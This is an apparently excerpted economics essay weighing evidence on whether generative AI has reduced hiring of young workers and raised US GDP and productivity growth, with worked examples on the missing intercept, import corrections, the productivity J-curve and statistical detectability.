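By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 jobs they started with, the exposed groups had 89 left, 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the others. Growth in the less exposed groups accounts for almost half of this headline gap. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth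 of occupations and 6% in the whole sample.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. They did not dismiss more of them.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked Danish surveys about chatbots to official employment records. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers reported benefits. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, the study could rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. Another version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, finds the same for intensive users and early-career jobs.

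French firms also hired fewer young people. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. In the headline of Rahmoune's *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* (2026), this became 75,000 permanent jobs a year "destroyed" by AI.

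But hiring can fall without any loss of jobs if fewer employees leave. A firm with 100 employees, 20 of whom leave each year, has to hire 20 people to stay the same size. If only 15 leave, it has to hire only 15. Contract terminations did fall in France, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

In November 2026 Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics, a news site, reports that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

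| Country | Data | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Payrolls of 3.5–5 million full-time workers, to June 2026 | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | A 19% gap in employment |
| Denmark | Surveys of 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces, linked to official records | Workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots, and others | No effect above 2% on earnings or hours |
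| France | Hires and terminations by occupation, and firms' reports of AI use | More and less exposed occupations; intensive users and other firms | Fewer young hires, no clear difference in total employment |
| Canada | Statistics Canada's study of hiring | Jobs with more and less exposure | Youth hiring fell in both |

The Danish survey figures come from Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

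These results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish study compares adopters with non-adopters, so it would miss a fall in hiring across a whole occupation, for example because all its employers expected AI to do junior work soon. It also covers only the first two years, when AI could do much less. But if AI itself were replacing young workers, their employment should have fallen most in the workplaces that encouraged its use. Meng and Chen (2026) note in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that the decline in Denmark was not concentrated in those workplaces.

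### The missing intercept

All four studies compare one group with another, so they measure a relative gap. The same gap is compatible with very different effects on total employment.

Suppose a country has 1,000 jobs, of which 200 are exposed to AI. In every row of this table, AI leaves exposed employment 19% lower relative to other employment:

| Effect of AI | Exposed jobs (200 before) | Other jobs (800 before) | Total |
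| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduces both | 154 (−23%) | 760 (−5%) | 914 |
| Reduces only exposed jobs | 162 (−19%) | 800 (0%) | 962 |
| Moves people to other jobs | 168 (−16%) | 832 (+4%) | 1,000 |
| Raises demand for other work | 178 (−11%) | 880 (+10%) | 1,058 |

Economists call this problem the missing intercept. A comparison across occupations estimates a slope, which is how much the change in employment varies with exposure to AI. The intercept is the change that AI causes even in jobs with no exposure, and it cancels out when researchers subtract the change in less exposed jobs from the change in more exposed ones.

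In the third row, 32 people leave exposed jobs and all of them find other work. Each counts once as a loss in the exposed group and again as a gain in the other group, so the gap between the groups is 19% although nobody is unemployed. The last row has the same percentages as the US data, but it may still be wrong, because employment would have changed without AI too.

AI can help or harm workers in the comparison group. Young people who can't find office jobs may compete for work in shops and restaurants, leaving fewer openings for others. Building data centres, meanwhile, creates jobs for electricians and builders, whose exposure is low. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, according to the Fortune article *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

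Comparing young workers with older ones in the same occupation removes shocks that hit the whole occupation, but it still doesn't identify the intercept, which is the effect of AI common to both groups. If AI lets experienced programmers do work that firms used to give to juniors, it may raise demand for experienced programmers. The age gap would then include older workers' gains as well as younger workers' losses.

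Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main sample also leaves out new firms. It contains only firms that were ADP clients throughout, so it can't include jobs at companies founded since 2021. They find a similar pattern when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP has few very small firms. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which argues that job losses show up before job creation, finds that US businesses that entered between 1978 and 1993 kept about 80% of their initial employment over their first five years. Jobs at new firms can therefore have a lasting effect on total employment, even if they appear late.

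### How large the direct loss could be

Although the gap can't give the total effect, it can give a rough upper limit on the jobs directly lost by the group that fell behind. In November 2022, 57% of the workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups. The age group makes up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so exposed young workers were at most 5.7% of it. If nobody who missed out on an exposed job found other work, the loss is at most:

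19% × 5.7% = 1.1% of employment

Measuring the shortfall against employment in November 2022 gives about 1.2% (21 points × 5.7%). Either figure is about a third of a percentage point a year over three and a half years. National payroll employment grew by 3.1% over the same period, so a loss of this size could easily go unnoticed in the total.

The limit is probably too high for the whole country. Highly exposed occupations are more common in the ADP sample than in the United States as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations also fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The confidence interval for the survey estimate includes zero. If this gap is a sixth as large nationally as in the ADP data, the direct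 loss is at most about 0.2%.

The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, 23 points in one and 21 in the other. They differ on education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did slightly worse than their peers in the ADP data but much better in the survey. Revisions to the survey's population weights explain part of the difference. The finding therefore looks solid for office industries but doubtful for the country as a whole.

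The calculation would understate the loss if AI also reduced employment among other workers, and the missing intercept makes that hard to rule out. Several studies found no clear difference between exposed and unexposed workers of all ages, but Meng and Chen argue the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a substantial loss.

US workers report that generative AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2% of their working time. If employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, employment would be about 1.4 to 2.2% lower. In one comparison that Meng and Chen re-estimated, for each hour of AI use, workers save about 0.36 hours, and the data are compatible with a loss of employment equivalent to as much as 0.39 hours. A second comparison gives a similar result. Both are therefore compatible with no job losses and with employers having turned all the saved time into job cuts. The calculation assumes, among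 other things, that displaced workers didn't move into the comparison group.

The two calculations use different data, and both give a possible loss of 1 or 2% of employment. A loss close to 2% would be serious but far from mass unemployment.

### Which jobs count as exposed

The result also depends on how researchers measure exposure. *AI Exposure* (Slok, 2026) compares five measures in current use. Two record what people do with AI in conversations with Claude and with Microsoft's Copilot. In the third, human experts judge which skills AI could handle in theory. In the fourth, ChatGPT rates its own usefulness for each task. The fifth counts mentions of AI in job advertisements.

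Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, finds that the last three give systematically higher exposure than the two based on use, because they ignore whether anybody has adopted AI or would find it worth the cost. (This explanation fits job advertisements poorly, since an employer asking for AI skills has usually decided to use AI.) In a follow-up, *How Exposed Is Your Job to AI?* (2026), the measures give similar results for hairdressers and dancers but very different ones for tax preparers, telemarketers and mathematicians.

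Reclassifying a single occupation can greatly change the gap between exposed and other occupations. Suppose there are 100 young programmers, 100 tax preparers and 100 hairdressers, and their employment changes by −20%, +5% and +10%. If tax preparers count as exposed, exposed employment falls by 7.5% while the rest grows by 10%, a 16% decline relative to the rest. If they don't, exposed employment falls by 20% while the rest grows by 7.5%, a 26% relative decline. Total employment falls by 1.7% either way.

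When occupations are divided into fifths by exposure, one fifth is always the most exposed, even if AI can do very little of its work. Neither that fifth nor the 57% in the calculation above is an estimate of how many people AI can replace.

The American finding holds up when the measure changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternative measures, and under each one employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13%. The finding depends more on how people use AI. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, but there was no such pattern in occupations where they mostly use Claude to help with their own work.

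A high exposure score doesn't indicate whether demand for the work will fall or rise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on freelancers in which demand for writing and translation dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

Slok's own study with Sania Edlich found that after 2023, wages grew 6.7% more slowly in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, while employment showed no significant difference. The study matched 321 occupations to labour statistics for 2015 to 2025 and measured exposure by actual use of Claude, according to The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls*. The employment result fits the ADP data, which show only a small difference across workers of all ages. The pay result is harder to reconcile with those data, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found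 little difference in base pay.

### Other explanations for weak hiring

Rising interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation, because US rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages firms from expanding. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity changes the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 17.9 to 17.8 points. This adjustment is weaker than it looks, because the sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Meng and Chen report that a Census Bureau study by Tucker, using government records, found a 12.4% decline for workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

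Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the fall since 2020 in young employment in the most exposed occupations, but little of the fall since ChatGPT's release. By mid-2020, young employment in these occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018–2019. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. A correction for over-hiring should have stopped there, but relative employment fell another 17 points.

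The tax explanation concerns software in particular. From 2022, US firms could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money. A start-up with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in programmers' salaries could owe tax despite making no profit. The tax change may well have reduced hiring of programmers, but it can't explain much of the overall gap, which hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations and shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, and the gap has widened from 15% to 19% since then.

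Remote work is harder to separate from AI because AI can often do the same work that people can do from home. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) makes this connection for France, where junior hiring in office jobs fell by 28%. Adjusting the American estimate for remote work lowers it only from 18 to 15 points, but another study found a much larger reduction using online professional profiles and job advertisements.

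Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation matters more, halving the estimate from 18 points to 9. If something other than AI has hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the lower figure is better. But AI may be especially good at replacing what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

The ordinary business cycle is another possible explanation. When firms stop hiring, people just starting their careers suffer most. Meng and Chen note that similar relative declines occurred around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI. The recent decline continued while total employment was growing, which counts against a simple recession explanation, but hiring has been weak across the economy.

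The best evidence that AI is partly responsible is that losses are concentrated among the young and where people hand tasks to AI, a pattern none of the rival explanations predicts. Firm-level evidence is less consistent. For example, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a study in which adoption of the coding assistant Copilot was associated with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. AI probably explains some of the gap, but current evidence doesn't establish whether it explains most of it or less than half.

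### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, so even if all the layoffs attributed to AI were in the US, they would be about 0.3% of the US total.

The count could far understate AI's effect, because firms can reduce employment without laying anyone off. In the ADP data, firms adjusted by hiring fewer people, and companies don't announce that they are recruiting fewer graduates. The 208,000 layoffs equal about 0.13% of US jobs, while the jobs that young workers missed out on equal at most 1.1%.

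Firms also have reasons to blame AI too much or too little for job cuts. Blaming AI can distract investors from weak sales or hide that a company hired too many people in 2021. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) says that the first redundancies attributable to AI have been mainly in finance and IT, but that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. A company may also cut staff to pay for data centres, in which case AI is in a sense the cause, though it hasn't taken over anybody's work.

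A company that has replaced people with AI may prefer to call it restructuring, because employees who think they are training their replacement are less likely to help introduce AI, and politicians and customers may object. Outsourcing also makes these job losses harder to count. If a bank replaces an outside call centre with AI, it lays off none of its own staff, and the call centre may report only that it lost a client.

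Layoffs often have no single cause. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees loses 6% of its sales, while AI lets it do the remaining work with 4% fewer people. It lays off 100 people and could truthfully cite AI, weak demand or both. A count that allows only one cause per announcement would record either 100 AI layoffs or none.

Records that don't rely on employers' explanations are more useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Claims data could reveal replacements that companies don't disclose, but not jobs they never advertised.

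## Checking the claim against national statistics

Spending on building AI and gains from using it can both raise GDP, so anyone looking for AI's effects in national statistics first has to separate the two.

### How data-centre investment enters GDP

The BEA calculates GDP from what people buy:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company builds a data centre in Virginia for $10 billion. It pays $3 billion to American builders and electrical firms and $7 billion for servers from Taiwan. Investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $7 billion, and GDP rises by $3 billion. Statisticians subtract imports to remove the foreign production included in the investment figure, not because imports make the country poorer.

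Growth depends on the change in spending. If the company builds an identical data centre next year, it adds nothing to that year's growth, and if it builds nothing, it reduces GDP by $3 billion. Goldman Sachs expects US investment in AI to reach about $600 billion in 2026, or 2% of GDP, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). If companies spent the same amount in 2027, that investment would add nothing to growth that year.

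Once a data centre opens, the computing it sells also counts towards GDP, as consumption if a household buys it and as exports if a foreign customer does. When an American firm buys computing for current production, it counts only as part of the value of what that firm sells. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that services from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has so far. Those sales would be evidence that customers value AI, but would not measure how much more productive it makes them.

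The import correction is large because about 90% of the relevant equipment comes from East Asia, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The national accounts have no separate line for AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, therefore add up software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results for two quarters, in percentage points of annualised growth:

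| Quarter | Before imports | Net imports | Contribution to GDP growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

The economist Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth in the third quarter of 2026 as investment in computers and software added. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, so in accounting terms nearly all of the growth came from elsewhere, including data-centre buildings, which Chinn's figure leaves out.

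### The claim about the first half of 2025

The best-known claim about AI and growth suggests almost the opposite. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth (Fortune, 2025). Excluding these categories, GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1%. Many people concluded that the American economy would not have grown without AI.

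The calculation doesn't support that conclusion, mainly because it leaves out the import correction. In the Virginia data centre example, if the rest of American production grows by $8 billion in the same year, GDP rises by $11 billion. The data centre contributes $3 billion of that, or 27%, because $7 billion of the $10 billion increase in investment went on imported servers. Without the import correction, the full $10 billion is counted, and the data centre's share becomes 91%. "GDP excluding the data centre" then appears to grow by only $1 billion, because the $7 billion of imports is subtracted from the rest of the economy.

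Estimates that try to isolate AI's contribution are much lower. Pantheon Macroeconomics estimated that AI-related spending added half a percentage point to annualised growth in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, later said that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in all of 2025, according to Gizmodo. Goldman had earlier estimated that AI added about $160 billion to "true" GDP between 2022 and 2025, but that official GDP included only $45 billion of this, according to Fortune (2025). Even $160 billion amounts to only about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

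Furman's categories also include much that has little to do with AI, such as ordinary office computers and payroll software. Investment in computers grew at annual rates of 104% in the first quarter and 62% in the second. But Carpinelli and colleagues find that software, which grew more slowly but from a base about three times as large, made a comparable contribution.

A share of growth is also unstable when growth is low. In August 2025, the official figure for growth in the first half of the year was 1.1%. Current data show growth of 0.1% in the first quarter and 4% in the second (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), an average of about 2%. A contribution of one percentage point would be 91% of the old figure but about half of the new one.

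Finally, even a correct share of growth doesn't show how much the economy would have grown without the boom. Furman himself said it was "probably not the case" that growth would have been close to zero, because interest rates would probably have been lower (Hill, 2025, *Data center investment drives US economy growth*). TechStory paraphrases him as guessing that the economy would have grown about half as fast.

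Later evidence suggests that the boom held back other investment less than this guess implies. Goldman's economists estimate that AI borrowing raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and reduced their investment by perhaps $10 billion, or 0.03% of GDP. Their estimate leaves out any effect on the Fed's interest rate. Data centres also draw builders away from other projects, because building data centres earns more than twice the margin.

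Rising share prices may have had a larger effect than the investment itself. In Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*, Chinn cites research that attributes about half of 2025's 2% growth in consumption to increased wealth. Consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, so this could have added around 0.7 percentage points to GDP growth. Only part of the new wealth came from AI, and some of the extra consumption went on imports. Still, adding up investment in computers and software would miss this effect.

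### Faster productivity growth, and when it began

Gains from using AI should appear in productivity figures instead. American productivity growth has picked up, but how much depends on the dates and the measure. The table compares Chad Syverson's August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, with Li's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), Çakır Melek and Miller's *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (2026), and Philip Luck's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by CSIS.

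| Source | Earlier growth in output per hour | Recent growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syverson | 1.5% (2010s) | 2.2% (since mid-2022) |
| Li | 1.5% (2005–2022) | 2.5% (2023 to mid-2026) |
| Çakır Melek and Miller | 1.2% (2010–2019) | 2.5% (mid-2022 to mid-2025) |
| Luck | 1.3% (2013–2019) | 2.4% (since 2022) |

The newest official figures are close to Syverson's. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), and by 2.1% from a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) release *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. BLS will probably revise both figures up, because it published them before the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of GDP growth for that quarter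 from 3.4% to 4.3%.

If annual growth stayed at 2.2% instead of 1.5%, GDP per person would be about 7% higher after a decade. But Syverson thinks the timing is evidence against AI being the only initial cause. The acceleration began in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released and when AI investment was still small. It coincided with a wave of new businesses and job changes after the pandemic. AI could have begun to contribute later, which becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

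Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the productivity pickup mostly predates generative AI, though they expect AI's eventual effect to be large. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026.

### Better technology or busier workers

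Output per hour can rise because people have more equipment or because they work faster. A restaurant that was half empty last year and is full this year serves more meals with the same cooks and ovens, even though nobody has become better at cooking. Economists call this higher utilisation. The San Francisco Fed estimates it and subtracts it from total factor productivity (TFP) to try to isolate improvements in technology and organisation.

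Using these estimates, Li finds that additional capital and higher utilisation contributed 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth after the start of 2023, nearly double their earlier contribution. Utilisation-adjusted TFP grew by 0.7% a year, compared with 0.5% between 2005 and 2022 and 2% in the boom of 1996 to 2004. The rise from 0.5% to 0.7% accounts for only about a fifth of the one-point pickup in productivity growth in Li's data.

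The latest figures look even worse. In the four quarters to mid-2026, TFP rose by 1.1%, but utilisation-adjusted TFP fell by 0.42%, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, which it last updated in August. Taken literally, this would mean that American technology had deteriorated. The quarterly figures suggest a simpler explanation:

| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
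| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFP | 3.52% | 1.02% | 0.18% | −0.34% |
| Utilisation | 1.16% | 0.72% | 2.32% | 1.85% |
| Utilisation-adjusted TFP | 2.35% | 0.30% | −2.13% | −2.19% |

Technology doesn't improve at an annual rate of 2.35% in the summer and then get worse at 2.13% in the winter. The estimates for single quarters are mostly noise, and four of them are too few to establish that AI has had no effect. The average since 2023 is better evidence, and it shows a small improvement at most. (Syverson says that the acceleration also appears in TFP, so the correction for utilisation may explain much of the difference.)

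Luck offers another explanation for the pickup in productivity growth. Employers kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, then let the workforce shrink relative to output. Growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year compared with 2013–2019, while output grew at nearly its old pace. In the 1990s boom, output itself accelerated, to about 5% a year. Growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers, and none of six measures of AI exposure predicted where it would slow. If Luck is right, the faster productivity growth will end once employers have no surplus staff left.

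Luck finds that growth in capital slowed after 2019, while Li finds that capital contributed more. Both can be right, because capital per hour grows faster when growth in hours slows by more than growth in capital. Part of the contribution that Li attributes to capital may therefore come from the slowdown in hours that Luck finds.

Hours would also fall while output held steady if AI let firms do the same work with fewer people. Luck's comparison of industries makes this less likely for the early years. But his productivity data by industry end in 2024, before most firms had AI agents that could complete whole tasks, so they can't show what caused the growth of 2025 and 2026.

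### Comparing industries that use more and less AI

If AI explains the acceleration, industries that use more of it should have accelerated more. Syverson measures each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying its productivity growth by its share of hours worked. He then compares the change in this contribution from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025 with the sector's AI adoption in 2025.

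Sectors with higher AI adoption tended to increase their contribution more, but the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance. It is weak largely because retail productivity accelerated sharply even though few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as large and much less likely to be a coincidence. Syverson includes this version but warns that dropping an inconvenient sector means "treading on thin statistical ice". Other sectors may happen to strengthen the link, and anyone who removes retail for weakening it should check for those too.

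Another problem is that about half of the period from 2019 to 2025 came before ChatGPT, so generative AI did not cause any sector's productivity gains in 2020 or 2021. Weighting sectors by hours instead of value added also understates the importance of sectors such as information.

Çakır Melek and Miller of the Kansas City Fed avoid most of these problems by using later dates and value-added weights. Industries with AI adoption 10 percentage points higher tended to have productivity growth about 2 points faster. Adoption explains 19% of the variation in growth between industries, but only 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution rose. For instance, manufacturing increased its contribution more than the information sector did, despite using less AI.

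Industries with high AI adoption may have been growing faster all along. Soto and colleagues group industries by high, medium and low exposure to AI. They find that productivity grew faster in the high group, but that the trend in each group was fairly consistent over time. Li, whose comparison ends in 2025, finds that professional services increased their contribution more than other industries, while information, finance and education, which also use a lot of AI, did not.

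The pickup is also narrow. When Çakır Melek and Miller rank industries by their contribution, the top-ranked ones, which make up about 36% of the economy, account for all of the net growth. A new technology might well produce this pattern at first, but so might a boom with several unrelated causes.

On the whole, the industry evidence is compatible with a modest effect of AI and gives little support to a large one before 2026. Even a strong correlation would not establish the total effect, because comparing industries misses any effect AI has on all of them, as it does with jobs.

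### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can also be wrong in a predictable way while firms learn to use a new technology. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who developed this account, call the pattern the productivity J-curve. It arises because statisticians rarely record retraining and reorganisation as investment.

Take a firm whose employees work 100 hours and produce goods worth $10,000.

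1. The firm takes 5 of the 100 hours away from production and spends them on reorganising work around AI. It now produces goods worth $9,500 in the same 100 hours, so its measured productivity falls by 5%.
2. The reorganisation is worth at least the $500 it cost, or the firm wouldn't have done it. If statisticians counted it as they would count a new building, output would still be $10,000 and productivity would be unchanged.
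3. When the reorganisation is complete, the 5 hours go back to production. The improved organisation also adds $300 of goods. Measured output rises from $9,500 to $10,300, or 8.4%, while true output rises from $10,000 to $10,300, or 3%.
4. Even the 3% overstates the growth in TFP. The $300 is a return on the earlier investment of $500, but statisticians don't count the improved organisation as capital, so they attribute the whole gain to greater efficiency.

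The error in measured growth depends on whether this hidden investment is rising or falling. If the firm spent 5 hours on reorganisation every year, its measured output would always be $500 too low, but its measured growth rate would be almost correct after the first year.

Syverson and his co-authors found that, for earlier technologies, productivity could look too low for well over a decade, by more than 10% in total. Syverson concludes that slow measured growth despite wide use of AI wouldn't show that AI was having no effect.

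That conclusion is correct, but it makes the theory hard to test with growth figures alone, because slow growth could mean that firms are still investing and fast growth could mean that the investment is paying off. To be useful, the theory has to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong, and several such predictions are possible.

The first check concerns the size of the hidden investment. To hide half a percentage point of growth every year for five years, annual hidden investment would have to be higher by 2.5% of GDP, or about $750 billion, by the fifth year. That is more than American companies are spending on AI in 2026. If it were all staff time, it would take up about 4% of paid hours, or roughly two weeks a year for every worker. Surveys of how employees spend their time could detect that much retraining and reorganisation. If they found only a tenth of it, the J-curve could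 hide only 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

If the J-curve theory is right, early adopters should also recover first. Firms that reorganised around AI in 2023 and have since cut back on retraining should now be pulling ahead of similar firms that started later. If they still showed no gain by 2030, the theory would have failed for these firms. It would also help if people who explain weak figures with the J-curve named a date by which they expect productivity to rise.

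Measured productivity growth in the United States has risen, so the figures don't currently show the dip that the theory predicts. True growth may have risen even more, or the hidden investment may still be too small to noticeably affect the figures. Syverson says it is too early to know where on the curve the economy is.

### How long a gain takes to stand out

Even with perfect measurement, a lasting gain from AI could stay hidden for decades, because productivity growth varies so much from year to year. Suppose it varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. The average over several years then has a standard error of:

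1.3 ÷ √(number of years)

By the usual convention, a change stands out from chance when it is at least two standard errors. The number of years this takes is:

(2 × 1.3 ÷ gain)²

A gain of 0.3 points a year therefore takes about 75 years to stand out, and a gain of 1 point about seven.

The standard deviation of 1.3 points is an assumption, but the historical record gives it some support. Output has grown at least two points faster than employment in nearly a third of years since 1950, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If the average difference was 1.4 points, a standard deviation of 1.3 would produce this result in 32% of years. The check is rough, because a slightly higher average would imply much less variation. Halving the standard deviation would cut every waiting time to a quarter, so the 75-year wait would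 become 19 years.

The formula also assumes that we know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI, but we have to estimate this from earlier years, when growth varied just as much. The last column below uses a 12-year baseline, about as long as Syverson's period from 2007 to 2019.

| Lasting gain, points per year | Years to stand out, trend known | Years to stand out, 12-year baseline |
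| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 (Acemoglu's estimate) | about 1,400 | never |
| 0.3 | 75 | never |
| 0.7 (the pickup since mid-2022) | 14 | never |
| 1.0 | 7 | 15 |
| 2.1 (Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario) | 1.5 | 2 |

A 0.7-point gain could never be reliably detected in national statistics, however long we wait, because the old trend is estimated from only 12 years of data and the uncertainty about it is more than half the size of the gain. A longer baseline would reduce the uncertainty, but it would also include the computer boom of 1995–2004, when the trend was different.

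These waiting times are also optimistic because a gain of exactly two standard errors has only about an even chance of producing an estimate that large. An 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain when the trend is known would take about 14 years instead of seven. But unusually good years sometimes follow unusually bad ones, as happened around the pandemic, which makes a long average more reliable than the formula implies.

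Revisions add to the uncertainty. In March 2026 BLS lowered its figures for hours worked, which raised average productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. That revision was two-thirds the size of a 0.3-point gain from AI. The new figures for hours may now be too low. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* points out that the records used to correct them leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working, which could make productivity look higher than it is.

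The problem remains with a more sophisticated method. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of high rather than low productivity growth. At the end of 2025, that probability was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. When the researchers used only the data up to 1997, the model's results were also inconclusive about the 1990s boom, which had already begun.

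### What a flat total would rule out

Suppose productivity growth had stayed at 1.5% a year since mid-2022 instead of rising to 2.2%. An estimate from four years of data has a standard error of 0.65 points, so unchanged growth would be evidence against any steady gain from AI of more than about 1.3 points a year, provided that nothing else was pulling growth down. It would rule out AI having added 3 points a year since 2022. But it would be almost no evidence for or against a gain of half a point a year, which would be worth about $150 billion in the first year and more each year after.

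The actual pickup of 0.7 points is just over one standard error. Even if we knew the old trend exactly, the data would be compatible with a change in trend anywhere from −0.6 to +2.0 points. These four years of data are therefore consistent both with the claim that AI has already transformed productivity and with the claim that it has done nothing.

A four-year average is also a poor test of an effect that has only just started. If AI added nothing for three years and 2 points in the fourth, the average gain would be 0.5 points, well within the usual variation. This matters because AI has improved so much since 2023. The figures up to now can't refute the claim that AI began adding 2 points a year at the start of 2026, but if nothing else changes, new figures should start to confirm or contradict it by the end of 2027.
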